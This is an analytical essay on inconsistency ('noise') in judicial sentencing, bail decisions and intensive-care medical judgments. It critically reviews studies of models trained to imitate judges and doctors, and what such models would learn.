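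TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the median sentences of judges who worked in the same courthouse. The medians were identical in seven courthouses and more than 60 months apart in five. Half of all courthouses had a difference of at least 16 months. These are raw comparisons, and TRAC acknowledges that special circumstances may explain some of the differences.

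In Oklahoma City, by contrast, judges became more consistent with one another while moving further from the guidelines. Law360 describes Sentencing Commission figures on how far each judge's sentences were from the guideline minimum. In 2005–07, the highest and lowest of seven judges were 32.1 percentage points apart, and the average sentence was 1% below the minimum. In 2011–17, six judges were within 6.9 points of one another, but the average sentence was more than 19% below the minimum.

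### The cost of uniform rules

A rule can make judges agree without making their sentences fair. Under the guidelines, equal amounts of crack and powder cocaine led to different sentences. If that distinction was unjustified, the guidelines built the same bias into every judge's sentences.

Rules also don't account for factors their drafters left out. Before 1987, a judge could give a shorter sentence to a fraudster who had already lost a career and a reputation. Some critics complained that the guidelines stopped judges from considering such losses, so people who had suffered very different total punishments got the same prison term. Others might object to giving shorter sentences to people who had more to lose. Whether a fraudster who lost a career is comparable to one who didn't depends on values, and the guidelines settled that question for every judge.

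The guidelines also gave prosecutors more power. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, one prosecutor charges a defendant with a crime that carries at least ten years, while another would bring a charge that leads to five. A judge with full discretion could have corrected for this, but a judge bound by the guidelines often couldn't. Undercover agents could also influence the sentence by choosing how much of a drug to offer a suspect. Anderson and colleagues did not measure these effects, so their results don't show whether sentences depended less on chance overall or whether the role of chance only became harder to see. Stephen Trott had urged the commission to leave judges little discretion when he was a senior Justice Department official. Seven years later, as a judge, he decided that "the cure is worse than the disease".

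Rules affect the average sentence as well as the spread. Alabama introduced voluntary guidelines in 2006 and made them binding for some nonviolent offences in 2013. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* found that average sentences fell by around seven months after the first change and by almost two years after the second.

### Parole decisions before and after meals

None of these studies shows whether a judge would give the same sentence if shown the same case twice. This is hard to test because, as *Noise* observes, judges would probably recognize the case and repeat their earlier sentence. Researchers therefore test whether decisions vary with circumstances that should not matter, such as the time of day.

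The most famous example is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. They suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then fall back on the easier answer of refusing.

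That interpretation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that it wasn't. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. They succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no later one did, the rate would only fall from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

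In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner proposed another cause for the decline in favourable rulings during a session. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who never got tired or hungry and still found a substantial decline. Fatigue may also have had some effect, but we cannot tell from the data how much, and the original figures are a poor estimate of occasion noise in courts.

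### What a model would learn from each period

A model trained on the 1981 answers and given only the facts of each case could explain at most 45% of the variance in prison terms. Adding the judge's name would raise the limit to 66%. The remaining 34% comes from how individual judges responded to particular cases, and a model could learn only the patterns that repeat. Without the judges' names, a model trained to minimize squared error would give the young bank robber the average term, which might serve none of the judges' aims well.

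Before 1987, federal judges chose sentences knowing that a parole board might release the prisoner early. Congress abolished federal parole for crimes committed after the guidelines took effect, so if a model copied those sentences today, people would stay in prison for much longer than the judges expected.

Sentences from 1987 to 2005 would be the easiest to predict, because a model could recover much of the sentencing grid from them. Its accuracy would be weak evidence of what judges valued, since they often had no choice. The model would also treat the prosecutor's charge as a fact about the crime, so it could consistently give one person five years and another ten for the same conduct if they were charged differently.

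Since 2005, departures from the guidelines have again contained information about judges' values. If a developer gives the model the guideline range and the judge's name, the model can distinguish a departure that most judges make, as in Oklahoma City, from one that depends on who hears the case. Adding the time of day would probably improve its predictions wherever courts schedule cases as the Israeli parole board did. But the model could not distinguish the effect of a tired judge from the effect of weaker cases being heard late, and it would predict a harsher decision for a defendant heard late either way.

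## Models trained on the bail decisions of individual judges

Unlike sentencing data, bail data include hundreds or thousands of decisions by a single judge, enough to train a model on that judge alone, and a checkable outcome for everyone the judge releases. Researchers can use those outcomes to test whether the judge or a model of the judge chose better.

### Magistrates in Houston

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues trained models on the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county used to set bail from a written schedule, which started at $500 for a misdemeanour and rose in steps of $500 depending on the charge and the defendant's record. A legal settlement in 2019 gave magistrates much more discretion. Most people arrested for misdemeanours now go home without a hearing. Others, such as people accused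 of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate, who chooses between two kinds of bond. With a personal bond, the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing in advance. With a secured bond, the defendant stays in jail unless someone puts up the money. To impose a secured bond, the magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger the public, but the rule doesn't specify how much risk justifies one.

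The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of them. Manchanda and colleagues left out cases in which court staff had already found the defendant suitable for release and the magistrate agreed in writing, so the refusal rate across all defendants was lower.

The models were decision trees, short series of yes-no questions that end in a prediction. A tree might predict a secured bond based on whether the defendant is over 24 and then whether there are earlier warrants. Researchers usually fit the single best tree, but very different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well. One good tree for Magistrate 17 used the defendant's age, while another used medical conditions but not age. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues therefore collected every tree, up to five questions deep, that scored within 1% of the best. These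 collections, called Rashomon sets, ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

If every tree in the set got a case wrong, the researchers labelled the decision unexplainable. These decisions made up about 18% of all cases, ranging from 2% to 33% depending on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for 100 of them and found an explanation every time. Some were clerical errors, such as a form on which someone had ticked more than one type of bond. Others depended on events outside the county. For instance, the magistrate knew that one defendant had missed court because they were in custody elsewhere, but the database did not include this. In the remaining cases, the data left out important details. For example, two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but the one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond,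 while the one who had repeatedly punched a spouse and hit a three-month-old child did not.

Most of what Manchanda and colleagues call noise here is a fault in the data rather than in the decisions. A magistrate who treats those two assaults differently isn't being inconsistent, but a model that sees only the charge has to treat the difference as random. The check can't rule out real inconsistency. Magistrates must explain why they impose a secured bond, so a reader will usually find a reason on the form, but the same magistrate might still decide differently next week.

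### How well the trees fit

Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplainable cases and fitted one new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of those decisions. The researchers concluded that magistrates mostly behave like simple algorithms.

Some of that fit comes from the removal itself. Suppose a magistrate's best tree matches 78 of 100 decisions and misses 22, and every other good tree misses the same 18 of those 22. With those 18 removed, the best tree matches 78 of 82, or 95%, although the magistrate has not become any more predictable. For Magistrate 4, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal, and the new tree matched 92% afterwards. A model in use would also face the awkward cases, because nobody can identify them in advance.

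A program that refused everyone a personal bond would match 82.5% of the original decisions, so even a high match rate has to be compared with that baseline. Many of the first trees scored below it because the training gave the rare grants as much total weight as the common refusals. This weighting makes sense for finding out what leads a magistrate to grant a bond, but it also makes the trees predict grants far more often than magistrates make them.

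A tree can also fit decisions well but miss the reason for them. Some magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities wanted to detain, apparently because they expected those authorities to take over the case. A model trained on their decisions would learn to treat an immigration hold as a reason for release, even when the authorities were not going to take custody of the defendant.

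### Magistrates compared with themselves and each other

A decision tree that fits one magistrate often fits another badly. The trees for Magistrate 16 mispredicted about 6% of that magistrate's own decisions, but made far more errors on those of Magistrates 1 and 8. Age was an important factor for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was important for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important factors for 12 magistrates. That could reflect discrimination or facts missing from the data, but a model trained to imitate those magistrates would learn the pattern in either case.

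Manchanda and colleagues report that Magistrates 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The two never decided the same cases, so this figure compares the predictions of trees trained on their decisions. The published statistics imply that these trees disagreed in about 56% of all cases. Two real magistrates who each granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases could disagree in at most 35%, and only if they never granted one to the same person. Some of the apparent conflict therefore probably comes from trees that predict too many grants.

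Another test used actual decisions. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers sampled about 1,000 cases decided by the first and matched each with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the other. Similar cases had the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did, a rate Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing.

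Random guessing should have done better than that. If two magistrates ignored the facts and each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random, they would agree in

0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71

or 71% of cases. Matching similar cases should raise the figure further. Differences between magistrates are an unlikely explanation, because chance agreement would average 55% only if the typical magistrate granted about 34% of personal bonds, almost twice the overall rate.

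The researchers may have sampled so that half of the starting cases were grants, which would make chance agreement 50%, the baseline they use. But they describe the sampling as random and don't mention balancing. With a baseline of 50%, the 76% agreement within magistrates corresponds to a kappa of 0.52, and the 55% agreement between them to a kappa of 0.10. With a baseline of 71%, the kappa within magistrates is only 0.17, and the agreement between them is worse than chance.

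The gap between the two figures is also probably too wide. Before this test, the researchers removed decisions that didn't fit each magistrate's own pattern, which raises magistrates' agreement with themselves much more than their agreement with others. Magistrates also heard somewhat different mixes of cases. A program correctly guessed which magistrate had decided a case 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, after allowing for different caseloads.

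Trees trained on one magistrate's decisions predict another's poorly, which still suggests that magistrates follow different rules, as the sentencing judges did. But the 76% and 55% figures don't reliably measure how consistent the magistrates are. The 24% disagreement within magistrates doesn't measure occasion noise either, because two similar cases may differ in ways that matter.

### A model of New York's judges against the judges

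The Houston study did not test whether any of these decisions were good. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did so with 554,689 cases from New York City. State law told judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. They released 74% of defendants, of whom 15% missed a court date. (The figures here come from the working paper. Kleinberg and colleagues published the article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018.)

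One model was trained on outcomes, to predict which defendants would miss court. Another, called the predicted judge, was trained on the judges' decisions, to predict whom they would jail, and received no information about what defendants did after release.

Comparing either model with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency and started with the people whom the most lenient fifth had released, since the outcomes for all of them were known.

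The second most lenient fifth of judges saw similar defendants but jailed an extra 6.6% of them, and missed court dates were 9.9% lower as a result. The researchers calculated that missed court dates would have fallen by 13.4% if the most lenient fifth had jailed the same extra number, starting with the defendants whom the predicted judge rated most likely to be jailed. The table gives the same comparison for each fifth and for the model trained on outcomes.

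| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates under the judges | Fall under the predicted judge | Fall under the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

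Using the models could instead have matched the judges' results with fewer people jailed. Achieving the second fifth's 9.9% reduction would have required jailing only 4.7 percentage points more defendants with the predicted judge, and only 2.8 points more with the outcome model.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that the predicted judge, a model trained only to imitate the judges, outperformed them and achieved roughly half the gain of the outcome model. It achieved 43% to 52% of the outcome model's saving in jail places, or 34% to 48% of its additional reduction in missed court dates.

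The predicted judge may have done better than the actual judges because it combined the views of many judges, whose individual errors could cancel out. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues built seven more models, each trained on the decisions of one judge with at least 5,000 cases. Each of these also did better than the actual judges, so combining many people's views can't be the whole explanation. However, the models were compared with the average results of each fifth, which doesn't directly show that each model beat the judge it had learned from. The seven busiest judges may also have been better than most.

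The predicted judge also beat the real judges in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. That dataset doesn't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't repeat the single-judge test.

### Why a copy can beat the original

Psychologists explain this result with the lens model equation. It splits a person's accuracy into the part that comes from a consistent use of the recorded facts and the part that comes from everything else. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it as

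rₐ = G·Rₛ·Rₑ + C·√(1 − Rₛ²)·√(1 − Rₑ²)

Each symbol is a correlation:

- rₐ is the person's accuracy, the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula can predict the outcomes from the recorded facts.
- Rₛ is the person's consistency, meaning how well a linear formula can predict their judgments from the same facts.
- G is how closely the predictions of those two formulas agree. It is high if the person gives the facts roughly the right weights.
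- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person knows something useful that the formulas miss.

The derivation of the equation starts with judgments and outcomes scaled to a variance of 1. The formula for the person splits each judgment into a predictable part, with standard deviation Rₛ, and a remainder, with standard deviation √(1 − Rₛ²). The formula for the outcomes splits them in the same way, with Rₑ in place of Rₛ. Neither remainder is linearly correlated with the recorded facts, so the correlation between judgments and outcomes is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the two predictable parts and the second from the two remainders.

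A linear model of a judge keeps only the predictable part of the judgments, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ. Suppose a judge has G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0.

accuracy of the judge = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448

accuracy of the model of the judge = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The model is more accurate than the judge because it applies the judge's own rule every time, while the judge departs from it for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the judge were perfectly consistent, Rₛ would be 1 and the model and the judge would be equally accurate.

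The model still weights the facts as the judge does, even where the judge is mistaken. A formula fitted to the outcomes would score 0.7 in this example, so the model of the judge achieves 44% of the possible improvement. The New York results were similar, probably for the same reason. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges gave too little weight to facts such as a defendant's earlier record. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the outcome model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear. A model trained to copy the judges will repeat the consistent part of that error.

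If C is large enough, the judge wins. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens when C exceeds 0.26. At C = 0.4, the judge's accuracy is 0.62 and the model's is still 0.56. A low Rₛ is therefore not proof of noise. The judge may be using good information that isn't in the file, or a sound rule that a linear formula can't express. (The equation applies exactly only to linear formulas, whereas the New York models combined many decision trees and the decisions were yes or no. The same reasoning carries over, but not the precise numbers.)

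### The usual size of the gain

Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping. Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies of it, covering 52 tasks from medicine, business, education, psychology and other fields. On average, replacing people with linear models of their judgments raised the correlation with the right answer by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

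Novices gained 0.12 on average and experts only 0.03, with an interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so the evidence that a model improves on experts is weak. Kaufmann and Wittmann also estimated what the gain would be without measurement error and similar flaws. For the 44 tasks where they could do this, the estimated gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and experts gained slightly more than novices. The estimated benefit to experts therefore depends heavily on the method of analysis.

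Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the model did better in 42 of the 52 tasks. But their results for each task include only 35 gains, with 6 ties (to two decimal places) and 11 losses. The largest losses came from a study in which people estimated patients' IQs from their responses to inkblots. Clinicians beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17, and students beat theirs by 0.19. In another study of the same kind of task, the model beat the clinicians by 0.05. Managers beat their models by 0.08 when predicting which insurance salespeople would succeed, and polygraph examiners beat theirs by 0.06 when judging whether people were lying.

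The gain was zero for four tasks in which people forecast temperature and rainfall. The forecasters may already have been so consistent that a model had little noise to remove. The two largest gains, 0.67 and 0.73, came from a single study of eight students.

The method may help most when people know little about the subject. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans to estimate, without feedback, average monthly temperatures in cities around the world. Models trained on the estimates improved accuracy, most for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are opposite to those in the United States.

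### Judges who know something the model doesn't

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a computer-generated risk score for each defendant, with a recommendation to release or detain, and could override it. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, counting how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

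Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group and trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as the New York judges had, while the more skilled judges did better than the model of theirs. The more skilled judges were partly lucky, because the researchers had sorted the judges by the same results, but the differences between judges tended to last. A judge whose early record suggested a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's later had a rate 0.69 points above it on average.

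At any given release rate, the two models led to nearly identical rates of misconduct. A developer who trained a model only on the best judges would therefore have gained almost nothing over one who used the worst, because the two groups of judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and differed in how they used everything else.

In a survey, the more skilled judges placed more importance on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting money bail, while the less skilled judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This is occasion noise with a known trigger, and a model without information about earlier hearings will average it out.

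In principle, a developer could preserve the better judges' skill by recording more of what they notice. Angelova and colleagues tried adding facts from the pretrial reports to the data, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone number. The model of the more skilled judges improved a little and the model of the less skilled judges got a little worse, but neither change was clearly larger than the margin of error.

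### Aims that the outcome leaves out

All of these comparisons count a decision as better if fewer people miss court or commit crimes. A judge with other aims might reasonably disagree. Suppose a judge normally jails defendants whose records imply a 40% chance of missing court and releases those whose records imply a 20% chance. One day, the judge releases a higher-risk defendant who is the only carer for a small child, and gives the last place in the jail to a lower-risk defendant instead. That raises the expected number of missed court dates by 0.2. If the file doesn't mention the child, a model of the judge will remove the exception as noise. The model will then score better on court appearances, but the child will lose its carer.

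Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. New York law allowed judges to consider family and employment only as evidence of flight risk, but some judges may have considered them for their own sake, and the data included neither. As indirect evidence, they cite a 1981 Philadelphia experiment that gave risk-based guidelines to eight of 16 judges. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing every aim correctly would have ignored the guidelines.

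Judges may also follow a guideline because it changes the consequences they face for a decision. Albright's results in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* are consistent with this explanation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A judge may, for instance, worry less about being blamed for a release if an official tool had supported it. The Philadelphia judges may have complied for the same reason, even if they had been weighing other aims sensibly before. Because such recommendations change judges' decisions, a model trained on those decisions will partly be learning from the earlier algorithm.

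Angelova and colleagues tested more directly whether judges had other aims. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The same was true within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or severity of charge. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their release decisions. These results make it unlikely that most of the judges were trading accuracy for fairness or to prevent worse crimes. They don't rule out that judges showed mercy to individuals for reasons no one recorded.

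The comparisons also don't determine how many people a court should jail. With a better ranking of defendants, New York could have had fewer missed court dates for the same number of people in jail, or fewer people in jail for the same number of missed court dates. The choice between them depends on values. The mid-Atlantic judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. A model trained on their decisions can rank defendants more consistently than the judges do, but someone still has to choose the cut-off for release. A developer who uses the judges' average release rate settles the tradeoff between liberty and safety by default.

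There is little evidence that a model of the decider does better than the decider when decisions have no checkable outcome. Only 4 of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used a subjective standard of accuracy, such as one physician's opinion of how severe a patient's heart failure was. The average gain in those tasks was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Researchers can estimate Rₛ from a judge's past sentences, but they need an outcome to estimate G, Rₑ and C. A model of a sentencing judge would be more consistent than the judge. But if the judge sometimes reduced a sentence for a good reason that was missing from the file, the model would remove those reductions along with the noise.

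## Intensive-care doctors judging severity and life support

Medical researchers have studied inconsistent decisions for decades, mostly without calling them noise. For a scoping review (a survey of existing research), Dlugos and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed in late 2023 for "medical decision making" together with "noise" or "random variability". Only 11 of the 2,082 results qualified, along with three studies from other papers' reference lists, and none of the 14 discussed noise as such. Medical researchers usually write about inter-rater reliability (agreement between doctors) and intra-rater reliability (a doctor's agreement with their own earlier answers).

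The review gives no overall rate of agreement, and the studies are probably too different for one to mean much. When the American surgeons were asked a second time, the share of answers that changed ranged from under 10% to over 40%, depending on the case. In a Canadian study of weakened arteries in the brain, at least a tenth of the doctors disagreed with the majority's choice in at least a third of the cases. Neurosurgeons estimated a patient's chance of functional recovery six months after a severe head injury, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Among those who had received an evidence-based prognosis, the middle half ranged from 10% to 50%, so the evidence did not bring their estimates closer together.

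Dlugos and colleagues also report level noise in eight studies and pattern noise in seven, but these counts are unreliable because the review sometimes mislabels one type as the other. In one study, for example, some critical-care doctors ordered many treatments and others few, whatever the case. This is level noise, but the review classes it as pattern noise.

The search terms would also miss research that uses other names. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) gave three emergency specialists the same 117 records and the same checklist of valid reasons for inserting a urinary catheter. One specialist found no valid reason in 1 patient, another in 10 and the third in 30. Much of the gap came from a single item, bladder problems caused by nerve damage, which one doctor ticked for 44 patients and another for none. They probably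 interpreted the item differently, and a clearer definition might remove that kind of noise without settling a question about values.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when models learn from different doctors. Eleven intensive-care consultants (senior specialists) at a Glasgow hospital had labelled the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each record gave six values from a single hour: heart rate, blood pressure, the oxygen level in the blood, the concentration of oxygen supplied, and the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two drugs that support the circulation.

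The consultants' agreement on the 60 records, corrected for chance, was 0.38 (kappa). Unrecorded facts often explained disagreement among the Houston magistrates, but they can't explain it here because the consultants saw only the six numbers.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died within the hour. The average kappa between two models was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Kappa calculated across the whole group at once was 0.24 for the models, compared with 0.38 for the consultants. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave (0.17) than about those who were about to die (0.27).

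The models agreed less than the doctors did, even though a model's judgments don't vary from day to day. Each model had learned from only 60 records and had probably picked up chance patterns in them. The Bern records also came only from patients at one of two extremes, which may have affected the agreement scores because kappa depends on the mix of cases. The consultants' differences clearly carried over into the models, but we can't tell how much of the models' disagreement they caused. Other standard learning methods gave similar results.

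### Selecting consultants whose labels are learnable

To build one model from 11 consultants' labels, a developer would often use the majority label for each record. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared this with a vote that included only consultants whose labels a model could predict with more than 70% accuracy. They measured how learnable each consultant's labels were by training a model on four-fifths of the records, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every record had been used for testing. Depending on the consultant, the models predicted 50% to 77% of the labels correctly.

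On the Bern patients, the model trained on all the consultants' majority label was right 25% of the time. The model trained on the selective vote was right 44% of the time, better than almost all of the models trained on a single consultant's labels. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking whether labels are learnable before seeking a consensus.

However, a program that labelled every patient A would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers counted A as a forecast that the patient would leave alive and E as a forecast of death, so B, C and D always counted as wrong. The consultants had been asked to judge how ill the patients were, not to predict the next hour. A consultant who reserved A and E for exceptional cases would produce a low-scoring model, even if they had ranked the patients perfectly. Consultant 8, whose ratings were among the most learnable, gave an E to only 1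 of the 60 records. The model of Consultant 8 gave an E to 1.5% of the Bern records, so it could have identified at most 39 of the 1,300 deaths.

A second test took better account of the middle labels. The researchers took five hourly records for each of 1,064 patients and converted the models' labels to numbers, from 1 for A to 5 for E. In one version, a weighted average of 3 or less counted as a forecast that the patient would leave alive, and 4 or more as a forecast of death. Every consultant's model did better under this scoring than when only the extreme labels counted, and the selective vote beat the full vote only slightly.

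The correlation between a consultant's learnability and the accuracy of their model was 0.51 in the first test and −0.51 in this version of the second. Learnable consultants therefore appear to be better or worse judges of severity depending on how the researchers translate the labels into forecasts. With only 11 consultants, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Learnability is a poor measure of skill. A program could perfectly predict the labels of a consultant who labelled every patient C. If a consultant labelled 45 of the 60 patients A, a program that always answered A would be right 75% of the time, enough to pass the threshold. A program could also easily learn from a few dozen records how a consultant decides if they look only at the noradrenaline dose. Another consultant may be just as consistent but worry about noradrenaline only at certain combinations of heart rate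 and oxygen, and 60 records are probably too few to learn that rule.

A low score can therefore mean that the consultant's judgments are noisy, the rule is subtle, or there are too few examples. Showing consultants the same record twice would help separate these explanations. Sylolypavan and colleagues did not do this, but they plan to.

The selection favours consultants whose judgments consistently follow a rule (a high Rₛ in the lens model equation). It doesn't measure how well they weight the facts (G), so the doctors it picks may or may not be the best ones.

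Highly learnable consultants did not necessarily agree with each other. Consultants 2 and 8 were both highly learnable, but Consultant 2 gave the label C to 2 of the 60 records and Consultant 8 gave it to 22. The kappa between their models was 0.27, about the same as for an average pair. Learnable consultants also relied on different facts when assigning an A: Consultant 2 looked mainly at how much oxygen the patient was receiving, and Consultant 4 looked mainly at the noradrenaline dose. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may be clinically useful and that even a vote limited to selected consultants can erase them.

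The outcomes in this experiment also depended on doctors' decisions. Patients leave intensive care when a doctor decides they can, and most deaths there follow a decision to limit treatment.

### The same patient, opposite decisions

Continuing life support may save a patient's life or prolong their suffering. *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision* (Cook, Guyatt and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 1,361 intensive-care staff (149 senior doctors, 142 junior doctors and 1,070 nurses) at 37 Canadian hospitals. Each person read two of 12 scenarios and chose one of five levels of care, from comfort measures to full intensive care.

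More than half of the respondents agreed on a level of care in only one of the 12 scenarios. In eight scenarios, more than 10% wanted everything done for the patient and more than 10% wanted only to keep the patient comfortable. In those scenarios, we would expect a team of ten to include at least one person at each extreme.

The staff did agree that the most important factors were the patient's chance of surviving the current episode, chance of long-term survival, mental function before the illness, and age. They must therefore have disagreed about what those factors implied or how much each should count. Their choices varied with where they worked, how many beds their unit had, and how long ago they had graduated. They also varied with how likely the staff thought they were to withdraw life support compared with their colleagues. This suggests that some of the variation is stable level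 noise, and that people have some idea which way they lean.

Uncertainty about difficult cases explains only part of the disagreement. *Confidence in life-support decisions in the intensive care unit* (1998) analysed 1,306 completed questionnaires from the same survey. Respondents were very confident in 34% of their decisions, and senior doctors were more confident than nurses or junior doctors. The most confident answers still varied considerably, when they should have been much closer together if people had mainly been guessing. Nobody answered the same scenario twice, so we don't know how many of the confident respondents would have given the same answer a month later.

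Differences between specialties don't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. Almost 20 years later, *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* compared intensive-care specialists with internists, who treat adults on general wards, and found poor agreement within both groups.

Selecting doctors by learnability would be especially risky here. A doctor who never withdrew life support from anyone would get a perfect score.

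### How far doctors' values explain the variation

*Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* (Wilkinson, 2017) cites a study of one intensive-care unit in which some doctors limited treatment 15 times as often as others. The decision to limit treatment depended more on which doctor was in charge than on the patient's diagnosis or other illnesses.

For *Reasons for physician-related variability in end-of-life decision-making in intensive care* (2021), Nordenskjöld Syrous, Malmgren and colleagues interviewed 19 specialists from five Swedish units about why doctors differ in these decisions. The specialists cited doctors' values and personalities and different interpretations of what patients wanted, but also less defensible causes, such as fear of criticism and avoidance of conflict. In a dataset, a decision to keep treating a patient to avoid an argument with the family looks the same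 as one based on a view about the value of life.

In *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support*, Gresiuk and Joffe (2011) surveyed nurses in four Canadian intensive-care units for children, because nurses see the decisions of many doctors. Of the 205 who replied, 74% disagreed that all the doctors had the same threshold for suggesting to a family that treatment be limited. About 61% of those who gave a figure thought that doctors' thresholds for the chance of survival differed by at least 10%, and 66% thought the same of thresholds for quality of life. For their own child, 27% would not have had equal confidence in every doctor's recommendation. These results are nurses' impressions, and only about half of the nurses replied. Gresiuk and Joffe also didn't ask what caused the differences.

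Doctors can differ on whether to withdraw life support even when the patient's wishes are clear. *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support* (Christakis and Asch, 1995) describes four hypothetical cases in which withdrawal matched both the patient's earlier goals and the family's current wishes. Doctors' willingness to withdraw still varied with their personal characteristics, including religion.

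If doctors rely on their own values when they don't know a patient's wishes, written wishes should make their decisions more alike. *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists* (Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 123 French intensive-care specialists. Eight real patients with severe chronic illnesses met a doctor, watched a video about life support and wrote advance directives, which set out the care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The specialists answered ten questions about treating each patient in two imagined emergencies. At least two weeks later, they answered again with the patient's directive in front of them. A score of 10 meant limiting treatment on every question.

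The average score rose from 4.9 to 6.0, so the directives changed decisions, but they did not make the specialists agree more. The typical standard deviation between specialists judging the same patient was about 2.1 points without the directive and 2.3 with it, calculated from the published results for each patient.

Smirdec and colleagues conclude that the doctors' preferences took priority over the patients' wishes. The doctors could also have been trying to follow those wishes but interpreting them differently, because the patients wrote in their own words about pain, dependence and their families, and rarely about specific treatments. Smirdec and colleagues note that readers agree far more about tick-box forms, with kappas from 0.70 to 1.00 in earlier research. They also found that religion, age and experience did not predict these specialists' decisions.

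The evidence that values contribute to the variation is therefore good, but none of these studies shows how much they contribute. Smirdec and colleagues asked the same people twice, and agreement between each person's first and second answers was only weak to moderate. But this doesn't measure occasion noise, because people were told the patient's wishes before answering the second time.

### Why the outcome does not show who was right

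When a doctor withdraws life support, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Suppose one doctor withdraws it from 100 patients, expecting all of them to die even with treatment, while another keeps treating 100 similar patients and 20 survive. The first doctor's forecasts look perfect because all 100 patients die, even though some might have survived with treatment.

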